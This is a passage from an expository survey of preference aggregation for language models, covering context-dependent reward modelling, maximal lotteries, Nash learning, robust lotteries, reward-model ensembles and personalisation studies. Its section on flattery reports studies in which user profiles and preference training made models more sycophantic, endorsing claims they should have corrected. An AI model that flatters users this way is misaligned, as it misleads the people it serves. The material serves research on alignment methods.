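Σ_c q_c max_y v(y, c) ≥ Σ_c q_c v(z, c).

This holds for every z, including the best fixed response, which ties only if it is also the best in every context with positive weight. The developer doesn't need to know the weights, because the best choice in one context doesn't depend on how common the others are.

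Head-to-head contests work the same way. In the earlier cycle of three contexts, no response wins the marginal tournament. But a system that gives the preferred response in each context beats any single response with probability (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.77, counting identical responses as a tie.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a medical question are laypeople, who prefer the simple answer with probability 0.8. The other 30% are experts, who prefer the technical answer with probability 0.9.

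| What the system does | Laypeople satisfied | Experts satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the simple answer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Always gives the technical answer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Always matches the context | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Always mismatches the context | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Many systems have to guess the context. A system that guesses correctly with probability α in both groups satisfies 0.83α + 0.17(1 − α) of users. This exceeds 0.59 only when α is above 0.42/0.66, or about 64%. A less accurate system should give everybody the simple answer.

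Overall accuracy can be misleading. A system that classifies everyone as a layperson is right 70% of the time but gains nothing. A system that recognises 90% of laypeople gains something if it also recognises more than 17.5% of experts.

A better rule is to give the technical answer only when the user is more than 3/7 (about 43%) likely to be an expert, the point at which both answers are equally likely to satisfy the user. If the system's probabilities are accurate, this rule never does worse on average than always giving the simple answer. The threshold should also reflect how much harm a mismatch does. If a mismatch did three times as much harm to laypeople as to experts, the threshold would rise to about 69%.

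### Context first, then preference

Pitis and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should model preferences in two steps, by first working out the context and then judging the responses within it. In their model, a user has an intent i, which gives each response y a utility u(i, y), and people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. If x is the prompt and z is an added context, the utility of a response to the bare prompt is its average over contexts:

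u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z|x) u((x, z), y)

Here p(z|x) is the weight of context z given the prompt. The model averages utilities instead of win probabilities, so it requires a common scale for benefits.

Let Δ be the true lead of one response over another for the bare prompt, and Δ_z its lead in context z. If hats mark the reward model's estimates, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z|x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|.

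The first sum measures mistakes about which response is better within each context, and the second measures mistakes about which contexts are likely. The bound follows from writing Δ − Δ̂ as Σ_z p(z|x)Δ_z − Σ_z p̂(z|x)Δ̂_z, adding and subtracting Σ_z p(z|x)Δ̂_z, and taking absolute values.

In the medical example, the simple answer leads by 1.39 units of utility among laypeople and trails by 2.20 among experts, so its average lead is 0.31. Suppose a reward model estimates these leads as 1.2 and −2.0, and the share of laypeople as 60%. Its average is then −0.08, so it ranks the technical answer higher. The bound allows an error of up to 0.19 from misestimating the leads and 0.32 from misestimating the share of laypeople, or 0.51 in total. The actual error comes mostly from the share of laypeople, and is only 0.39 because some of the mistakes cancel out.

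More detailed contexts make responses easier to judge but make the context harder to guess. With no context, there is nothing to guess, and all the error comes from judging the responses. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is this one". Judging would then be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as writing the ideal answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

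The preference-reversal dataset tests whether reward models respond to context. The context is either a criterion, such as a formal tone, or a scenario that explains why somebody wrote the prompt. People who checked 100 samples of each type agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, which had no recorded context, so GPT-4 supplied one.

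| Model | Reversals, no context | Reversals, criterion given | Reversals, scenario given | Real votes, no context | Real votes, guessed context | Real votes, context inferred from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| The same, trained on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
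| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

Without context, every model scores about 50% on the reversals, because each preference also appears the other way round. Scores are much higher when the context is stated. On real votes, a guessed context adds only one or two points for most models. Scores in the last column are much higher, but GPT-4 wrote those contexts after seeing which response the voter preferred, so they may partly reveal the answer. The gap between the last two columns suggests, but does not prove, that the main obstacle is working out the context.

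The models, all from 2024 or earlier, sometimes ignored the context. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer bad responses, one reward model's choices still matched the ordinary human preference in 72% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons.

A context can also persist across conversations. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as five invented users would, then write a profile of each user from some of those choices. The trained reward model predicted 53% of a user's choices without a profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, and 76% with one based on 32. With the true profile, it predicted 80%. These users had short, consistent descriptions, which probably makes their preferences easier to learn than those of real people.

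### A leaderboard for every prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ranking AI models. Chatbot Arena's usual leaderboard gives each AI model one score for all prompts. Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a score for each of 130 AI models on that prompt. The usual leaderboard is the special case in which each model's score is the same for every prompt.

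A simpler approach would be to sort the votes by topic and fit a separate leaderboard to each. But questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. The site would have to collect roughly half a million to a million votes to get enough on SQL. A single model trained on all the votes avoids this because it can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones.

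The researchers then sent each prompt to the AI model with the highest predicted score. The best router scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model available to it. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. When each system is scored on its weakest category of prompts, the router's lead was 51 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. The router mostly sent mathematics to one model and creative writing to another.

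This is good evidence that, with real users, picking a winner for each context can work better than picking one overall winner. But the context here is the prompt, which every chatbot already receives. The experiment doesn't measure how much a system would gain from also having information about who wrote the prompt.

### Adaptive aggregation

*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) considers a system that can only partly tell its users apart. The system sorts users into groups by what it can observe and learns a separate maximal lottery for each group. If a group has a Condorcet winner, that response has probability 1 in the group's lottery.

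The method builds on an urn procedure from Brandl and Brandt's *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021). Each ball in the urn is labelled with one option. A random voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, and the losing ball gets the winner's label. Occasionally a random ball gets a random label, so no option disappears for good. Over time, the options win in proportions close to a maximal lottery. Heymann replaces the urn with a neural network that takes a description of the user and outputs the contents of an urn for users who fit that description.

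In Heymann's experiments, users and options are points on a plane, each user prefers the nearer of two options, and the system is given only the grid square that contains the user. The learned policy won 50% of comparisons against the exact maximal lottery for each square, which is the best possible result against that opponent. It won 62% to 78% against Borda winners. These are toy experiments, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a language model.

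Users in the same square can want different things, like the students in the sky example, so the contest within each square is still a marginal tournament. This is why even perfect matching leaves 17% of users dissatisfied in the medical example. Most of them are laypeople who wanted the technical answer. The rest, 3% of all users, are experts who wanted the simple answer and would have been better off if the system had ignored their expertise.

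### Does learning about individuals help?

Personalisation takes this further by treating each user as a context. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting back 530 participants two years after they contributed to PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Without knowing which was which, each participant talked to four models: an ordinary model, one given a description of the user, one trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and one trained to adapt to each user's own preferences.

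Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. But the model that adapted to individuals was only marginally better than the one trained on everybody's preferences together. After two years, some of what the model had learned about each person may have been out of date.

Studies that use simulated users can't answer the question. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual participants' choices poorly.

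Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found even less benefit. Their reward model adds a part shared by all users to a user-specific part. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, the shared part predicted choices about three percentage points better than the original reward model, which scored 64%. Adding the user-specific part did not measurably improve predictions, even for people with more than 200 comparisons. For new users, learning that part from five comparisons made predictions about one point worse than using the shared part alone.

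The method can find individual differences when they are large. In an artificial population with conflicting tastes, a user's own reward model was 40 points more accurate than another user's. In the real data, this difference was about zero. Eldagla and colleagues note that weaker preferences, or ones their model represents badly, could still exist.

They also found that the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, which is a good reason to be cautious about impressive personalisation results.

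The results may be weak because what people want depends more on the occasion than on who they are. Somebody who wants a simple answer for their child and a technical one for work has no fixed preference for a personal reward model to learn. If this explanation is right, systems would gain more from understanding the current request than from building a profile of the user.

### Few comparisons and ever finer contexts

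If we split a context in two and choose the best response for each part, the average can't fall, by the inequality above. In practice, though, each split leaves fewer comparisons for finding the best response.

Suppose 60% of people in every context prefer the same response, but in 10% of contexts it is a different response from the usual one. With 21 comparisons per context, a developer could decide each context in three ways:

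| Method | Contexts with the wrong winner |
|---|---|
| Majority of that context's 21 comparisons | 17.4% |
| Overall favourite everywhere | 10.0% |
| Overall favourite, unless at least 14 of the 21 comparisons go against it | 7.6% |

Holding a separate contest in each context works worst here because small samples often favor the wrong response. Combining the two sources of information works best. The rule of 14 comes from Bayes' theorem, with the 10% as the prior probability that a context is unusual. Local evidence counts for more under the rule as the number of comparisons per context grows.

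Personalised reward models pool information in similar ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a standard design in which all users share response features but each user has their own weights on them, so a new user's data has to determine only the weights. *PerSPL* (2026) adds responses that nobody has compared and uses a partly trained reward model to predict each user's choices between them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into groups while learning a reward model for each group, because estimates for single users are unreliable when data are scarce.

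*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* shows that pooling pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of user when each user supplies only a limited number of choices, even if there are infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses make the types identifiable.

The best number of groups has to be found by experiment. In *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026), performance improved as the researchers divided users into more groups, peaked at ten, and then declined. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that accuracy on film-preference data rose from 73.0% with one group to 76.1% with 25. Disparity between groups was lowest with 20 groups and rose from 30 upwards, which the paper attributes to a shortage of data. But disparity also fluctuated between one group and 20, so the exact minimum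 may be partly due to chance.

More data wouldn't settle which divisions to make. A nurse with small children belongs with both nurses and parents, and the two groups may have different winners. A separate context for nurses who are parents would resolve this, but the problem returns for those who are also reading in a second language. If we keep dividing, each context eventually contains one person on one occasion, and there is nobody to compare them with.

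### Stated and inferred contexts

Users can state their context, but they may not tell the truth. This is often harmless. A layperson who wants the technical answer can get it by claiming to be an expert. In the medical example, if everyone claimed whichever identity led to the answer they wanted, satisfaction would rise from 83% to 100%.

Lying is a problem when a system is meant to treat people differently for reasons other than their preferences. A teenager may claim to be an adult, or somebody may claim to be a doctor to get details about dangerous doses. The system should treat such a claim as evidence and consider what would happen if it were false. A false claim to like short answers does no damage, so the system doesn't need to check it.

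Inferring the context avoids having to ask the user, but it risks stereotyping. *DAIQ* (2025) finds that language models infer people's demographic characteristics from neutrally worded questions, which can lead to "silent personalization" that the user never requested. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) cites evidence that models' responses reflect stereotypes about users' inferred race, gender, age, income or disability, and objects that this reduces people to "feature vectors".

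A better average can hide unequal benefits. Suppose a system recognises most male doctors as experts but mistakes most female doctors for laypeople. If it rarely mistakes laypeople for doctors, it satisfies more users than a system that always gives the simple answer, but female doctors benefit much less than male doctors.

One remedy is to adapt to what people say they need rather than to the group they seem to belong to. A system that asks users how much detail they want does not need to guess their gender. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues viewed methods that ask for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

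### Flattery

A contest within a context still measures only what people prefer, and some people prefer to hear that they are right. In the example about the safe dose of paracetamol, the dangerous answer would win if patients had their own contest.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, defines sycophancy as putting alignment with the user ahead of objectivity or accuracy, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, make the same distinction when they measure inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. They gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the invented user who sent them. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier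 conversation with a different invented user also raised it, so knowing about the particular user isn't the only cause.

The effect also appears with real users. Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students and asked several models for personal advice with and without that history. Profiles summarising the history increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

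Averaging preferences doesn't prevent flattery either. Kirk and colleagues found that training on PRISM preferences made models more sycophantic, including the model trained on everybody's preferences together. How much people reward flattery seems to depend on whom developers ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by a margin of 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which samples people across countries to study differences in values, the margin was slightly negative.

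A developer can limit the damage by deciding which parts of an answer may depend on the user. Tone, length and examples can reasonably vary, while the maximum safe dose of a painkiller should change only for medical reasons. This rule is harder to apply to political questions, where people disagree about which facts to emphasise.

### Fragmentation

If everyone gets answers that fit their existing views, people may end up with less in common. Critics have long made this complaint about "filter bubbles" in social media and recommendation systems. Jain and colleagues found some support for it in chatbots. When a model could work out a participant's politics from their history, its explanations of political topics reflected that person's views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

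*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user based on a survey, and the rest had no personal information. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it.

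People whose chatbot had memory, or had no personal information about them, became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose chatbot had a survey profile did not. So personalisation itself doesn't seem to cause this withdrawal. The trial was short and studied individuals, and it wasn't designed to detect a society slowly losing its shared understanding of the world.

### Companies and third parties

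The company that tailors the answers has its own interests. A drug manufacturer, for example, could sponsor a chatbot and use what it learns about patients to sell them its products. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) nonetheless prove, in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, that personalisation can help with this problem. In their model, several companies design chatbots to influence what users do, and each user then chooses the most useful chatbot.

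If the companies can offer different users different chatbots, they compete for each user separately, and a company that gives somebody distorted advice loses that person to a rival. Every user then does about as well as they would with a chatbot that fully shared their interests and used only the information that all the companies have. The main condition is roughly that the companies' biases differ enough for some mixture of their interests to match each user's. If each company must offer everybody the same chatbot, this result can fail, because a company may withhold useful information from everyone to prevent some users from acting on it. New users can also undo a good outcome when everyone gets the same chatbot, but not when companies can personalise.

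The theorem assumes that users can tell which chatbot is best for them, which is doubtful for medical advice. It also assumes that a user's benefit depends only on their own action and the state of the world, which leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will persuade a tenant to give up a deposit. The landlord may prefer the most persuasive letter, and companies competing for landlords would provide it at the tenant's expense.

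A developer could include the tenant's loss in v(y, c), and choosing the best response in each context would still be at least as good as giving any single response in every context. But landlords' comparisons don't measure that loss, so the developer would have to ask tenants too.

The inequality assumes that the value of an answer in one context doesn't depend on the answers given in the others, so it doesn't cover cases where people need to coordinate. Suppose two friends lose each other at a festival and each asks a chatbot where to wait. Each would prefer the nearest meeting point, but if the chatbot sends them to different ones, they won't find each other. They would both be better off with the same answer, even if neither would have chosen it.

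## Lotteries, sets and several answers instead of one winner

A system without access to the context can't match its answer to it, but it can still vary its answers by choosing among responses at random, with carefully set probabilities. It can also show the user several responses. These options matter most when the marginal tournament has no Condorcet winner, or when the winner leaves a large minority dissatisfied.

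### Maximal lotteries as a game

Two players each choose a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. A random person then picks the response they prefer, and the loser pays the winner one point. If the first player chooses a and the second chooses b, the first player gains P_ab − P_ba = 2P_ab − 1 points on average, which is the majority margin M_ab. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

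In a cycle, every fixed choice loses to some other choice, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a careful player randomises. A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that doesn't lose on average to anything the opponent can do. If p_x is the probability of response x, the condition is

Σ_x p_x M_xy ≥ 0 for every response y.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and linear programming finds it quickly. A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1. The survey by Halpern and colleagues traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and credits Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically.

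The earlier minimax example ended in a marginal cycle, in which a beats b with probability 0.605, b beats c with 0.51, and c beats a with 0.52. The margins are 0.21, 0.02 and 0.04. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery ties with each response:

- Against a: 0.04 p_c = 0.21 p_b
- Against b: 0.21 p_a = 0.02 p_c
- Against c: 0.02 p_b = 0.04 p_a

So p_b is twice p_a, and p_c is 10.5 times p_a. Since the probabilities sum to one, they are about 7% for a, 15% for b and 78% for c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response c has the highest probability because it loses only to b, and narrowly, while b loses heavily to a.

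One odd result is that an answer's share can fall when the answer improves. If b beat c with probability 0.55 instead of 0.51, b's share would fall from 15% to 11%, while a's would rise from 7% to 29%. A stronger b makes it more useful to play a, which beats b.

The guarantee is also modest. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons before the draw, but if the draw produces c, 51% of people would still prefer b.

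### Lotteries that survive averaging

Suppose the same lottery p is maximal in every context. Then for every context c and every response y,

Σ_x p_x M_xy(c) ≥ 0.

Multiply each inequality by the context weight q_c and add them up. Since the marginal margin M_xy is the weighted average of the margins M_xy(c), the result is

Σ_x p_x M_xy ≥ 0.

So p is also maximal in the marginal tournament, whatever the weights. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this property, called population consistency, to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016). Population consistency is a version of reinforcement for lotteries, and it shows how randomising avoids the conflict between reinforcement and always choosing the Condorcet winner.

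The property applies only if the contexts share an entire lottery, which they don't in the minimax example. The maximal lottery for context 1 gives a and c 44% each and b 11%. In context 2, a is the Condorcet winner and gets 100%. After averaging the two contexts, a gets 7%. So a response can be at least as likely as any other in both contexts but the least likely after averaging.

### Nash learning from human feedback

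Nash learning applies the same game to language models. Instead of a reward model that scores one response at a time, Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. They then look for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

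In practice, the language model being trained writes one response and an opponent writes another. The preference model's estimate serves as the reward. The opponent can be a blend of the current and original models, or a running average of past versions.

In the ideal case, both players in Nash learning can choose a separate strategy for each prompt, so the game splits into one contest per prompt and the policy plays a maximal lottery in each. Nash learning therefore treats each prompt separately but averages preferences over any context the prompt doesn't reveal. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can only approximate this ideal.

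A preference model can represent cycles, and its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on how often other responses appear in the data. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people whose averaged preferences form a cycle. If the types are almost equally common, the Nash policy gives each of the three responses about a third of the time, and a small shift in the mix of types changes these probabilities only slightly. Idealised RLHF gives one response every time, and the same small shift can switch it to another.

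*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the Nash objective yields a maximal lottery even if some people are indifferent between two responses, provided they choose between them at random. The paper also reports experiments in which a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, had to name a favourite colour. In one simulated population, 60% ranked blue first, red second and green last, and 40% ranked red first, green second and blue last. After 2,048 comparisons, standard RLHF almost always answered red, while a Nash-style method almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When green was removed, RLHF switched to blue. In a population whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the Nash-style method gave each colour about a third of the time, and RLHF always gave green.

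These results confirm that training can reach the lottery when there are three one-word answers. They don't show how closely training can approach it for open-ended responses, where near-duplicates are also a problem. Exact copies are harmless because they only split the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that even the slightest rewording can change the lottery. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.501, so the lottery always picks a. Now add a rewording of a that beats the original with probability 0.51 but loses to b with probability 0.501. The three responses form a cycle, and b's share rises from 0 to 83%.

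### Robust lotteries

Maximal lotteries can also be very sensitive to the context weights. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with English and Spanish speakers. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. In each comparison, the preferred model wins with probability 0.8. The lottery for the combined population picks model 1 about half the time if English speakers make up 49% of the weight, and every time if they make up 51%.

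Their remedy is to choose the lottery with the best guarantee over a range of plausible weights:

max over p, min over weights w, min over responses y of Σ_x p_x M_xy(w).

The developer makes a best estimate of the groups' weights, then sets ρ, the largest share of the total weight that the estimate might assign to the wrong groups. If ρ is 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. If ρ is 1, any mixture of the groups is possible, so the lottery protects every group separately. The calculation is still a linear program, whose size grows with the number of responses times the number of groups.

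In the sky example, the technical answer wins with probability 0.90 among students and 0.20 among parents. Suppose the developer has no idea how common each group is and gives the technical answer with probability t. Against each group's own favourite, counting identical answers as ties, the system wins

- 0.5t + 0.1(1 − t) of comparisons among students
- 0.2t + 0.5(1 − t) among parents.

The two win rates are equal at t = 4/7, where both are about 0.33. Compared with always giving the technical answer, randomising this way raises the win rate among parents from 0.20 to 0.33 but lowers it among students from 0.50 to 0.33. If the developer knows that students make up more than 3/7 of users, the technical answer wins under every plausible set of weights, so there is no need to randomise.

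Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, with users grouped by the language of their prompts. For the five most disputed pairs of AI models, two randomly drawn language groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ at 1, the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-off groups and lowered it modestly in the best-off ones. The same was true on HUMAINE, with users grouped by ethnicity.

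The robust lottery doesn't satisfy population consistency when there are three or more responses. Even if two populations have the same robust lottery, a different lottery may be best for a mixture of them, because the most damaging weights can change. A weaker guarantee still holds, that the best worst-case margin in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the best worst-case margins in the two populations. The lottery also protects only the groups the developer has data on, so a minority within the Spanish speakers gets no protection if nobody recorded who belonged to it.

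### Returning a set

A developer might instead keep every response in the top cycle or the uncovered set and let the user choose among them. Neither set indicates how strong each response is. For example, both sets contain all three responses in the cycle where the lottery assigns them probabilities of 7%, 15% and 78%.

Membership also changes abruptly when a win probability crosses 1/2, which makes the sets hard to use in training. Alqithami replaces each win or loss with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the win probability. At the setting used in his experiments, a win probability of 0.51 becomes 0.57, and 0.60 becomes 0.95. A chain of wins is roughly as strong as its weakest step, and a response's soft top-cycle score is the strength of its strongest chain to the rival that is hardest to reach. A response's soft uncovered score falls when some rival comes close to beating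 both it and everything it beats.

The smoothing can itself introduce errors, even when every win probability is exactly right. If a beats b and c with probability 0.501 each, and b beats c with probability 0.9, then a is the Condorcet winner and the only uncovered response, but b gets a higher soft score than a at the same setting.

The current version of the preprint reports mixed results. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted set and the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The synthetic tests have 24 competitors and include only cases where the correct set contains several of them but not all. Every method has the same training time.

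| Test | Method trained on soft scores | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, set chosen by soft score | 0.628 | 0.642 |
| Synthetic data, exact uncovered set of the predicted tournament | 0.668 | 0.633 |
| 36 sets of human rankings, using 10% of the records | 0.881 | 0.902 |

The first difference could be due to chance. The second is a real improvement, but the method recovered the exact set only 1.16% of the time, less often than the simpler methods. With 48 competitors, it returned 26 on average when the correct set had 13, so users would have to read twice as many responses as necessary and may not find the method more useful.

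On the human rankings, counting wins directly and allowing for uncertainty in small samples worked better than the trained method. Those rankings are a weak test of set-valued answers because nearly all of them have a single winner, but the result suggests that a developer should try simple counting first.

### Ensembles that reproduce the disagreement

A single reward model represents a 63% majority as one score difference. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight, with the weights summing to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the models that score a above b equals the share of annotators who prefer a. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

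An ensemble like this can reproduce a cycle even if each model has a consistent ranking, just as three orderly contexts did earlier.

A small ensemble is usually enough. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give each a reward model that matches their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers a to b, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 models therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. However, the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with known win probabilities, unless P = NP.

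Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower calibration errors than any single model that always predicts one side of a pair. Even two models that always disagree can beat that standard easily. If 63% of people prefer a, the two together predict 50% and have a squared error of 0.017, while a model that always predicts one side has an error of at least 0.37², or 0.137.

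Calibration also doesn't identify the real groups in the population. In the earlier example, half of people rank the responses a, m, b and half rank them b, m, a, so every comparison splits 50-50 and m is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them m, a, b and half rank them b, a, m, every comparison still splits 50-50, but m is the favourite of half the population. Two ensembles can therefore both be perfectly calibrated and recommend m at very different rates.

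Developers can use an ensemble to answer users by training a policy for each reward model, then showing the user all the answers, letting the user choose a policy, or drawing a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights. Each added reward model requires training another policy.

### Answers in proportion to their support

Random dictatorship, a method from social choice theory, draws a person at random and gives their favourite response. Each response's probability then equals the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data isn't enough to implement this method, as the example with a, m and b shows.

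*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who have each response as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite is *a* prefers *a* to every rival, so that share can't exceed *a*'s lowest win probability. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit. In the headache example, the limits are 0.55 for the one-line answer, 0.45 for the short paragraph and 0.05 for the full page. Dividing each by their total, 1.05, gives the last column below.

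| Response | People whose favourite it is | Maximal lottery | Idealised RLHF | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, one line | 55% | 100% | 0% | 52% |
| b, short paragraph | 40% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| c, full page | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Every response gets at least 1/1.05, or 95%, of its proportional share. The method is exactly proportional with two responses, but the guarantee weakens with many closely matched responses. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method based on win probabilities can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every population.

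The method has other advantages over maximal lotteries. Ranking a response higher never lowers its probability, and people can gain only a limited amount by lying about their preferences. In the headache example, the people who want a quick answer could not raise the one-line answer's probability above 55%, whatever they said about the other two answers.

But proportionality is incompatible with always choosing the Condorcet winner, because giving one response probability 1 leaves none for the responses other people prefer. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the method from being proportional to always picking the minimax winner.

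In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But RLHF and Nash learning never recommended some people's favourites, whereas the proportional version gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. The trade-off was much smaller when the researchers trained a small language model to answer in different styles. The proportional version beat the original model 84.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a standard method, and its lowest share rose from 38% to 50% of proportional. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, so these figures don't measure what real users want.

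Proportional randomisation also disappoints more people than always giving the majority's answer, because it doesn't match answers to the people who want them. If 55% of users want the technical answer and the rest want the simple one, giving the technical answer 55% of the time satisfies 0.55² + 0.45² of users, or 50.5%, while always giving it satisfies 55%. Randomising does spread the disappointment more evenly between the two groups.

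### Offering several responses

Showing users several responses lets them choose the one that fits their context. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a system that offers k responses and wins if the user likes at least one of them as much as a single rival response. They prove that some policy, sampled k times independently, achieves a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any rival. Two responses guarantee a win rate of about 67%, four guarantee 80%, and nine guarantee 90%.

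The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and wins if a random person prefers their response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player draws from the same policy π. By symmetry, each then wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can do better by switching to another policy, so no rival response can beat all k draws from π with probability above 1/(k + 1).

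No method can guarantee more in general. For example, if people choose among the responses purely at random, the rival is the favourite with probability exactly 1/(k + 1).

Sampling repeatedly from a Nash policy adds nothing when there is a Condorcet winner, because the policy gives the same response every time. Suppose 55% of users want the technical explanation of the sky and 45% want the simple one. Two samples from the Nash policy are both technical, so they satisfy 55% of users. Two samples from a policy that gives the technical answer 52.5% of the time would give about 88% of users something at least as good as a fixed rival answer, whichever answer that is.

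Deliberately showing one answer of each kind would satisfy everyone, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples for practical reasons. A system that learns to choose whole sets must consider a number of combinations that grows exponentially with k, while ordinary language models already produce single responses and can produce many in parallel.

Making the responses more varied may make each one worse. If a developer trains a policy for k responses but the user reads only l < k of them, the guarantee falls to l/(k + 1). With a policy trained for nine responses, a user who reads only the first is guaranteed just 10%. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that users may not want to read many responses. They have not tested the method on language models. Another model could choose a response for the user, but it would have to guess the hidden context, which the extra responses were meant to avoid.

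### Questions that need one answer

Random answers seem plainly wrong for some questions. If two people ask how much paracetamol is safe, the system shouldn't give one of them a dangerous dose because 45% of annotators preferred that answer. Showing both doses is little better, since the person doesn't know which is right. Random answers also fail when people need to coordinate, as with the two friends looking for each other at a festival.

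The natural reply is to remove wrong or dangerous answers first and randomise only among the rest. This works for the dose, because medical evidence can settle which answers are acceptable. It helps less with the morality of eating factory-farmed meat, where deciding which views to exclude is part of the dispute. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also consider removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, and prove that this need not harm calibration much. But disagreement with the majority is a poor test of whether an answer is acceptable, since unusual views can be correct and popular ones can be dangerous.

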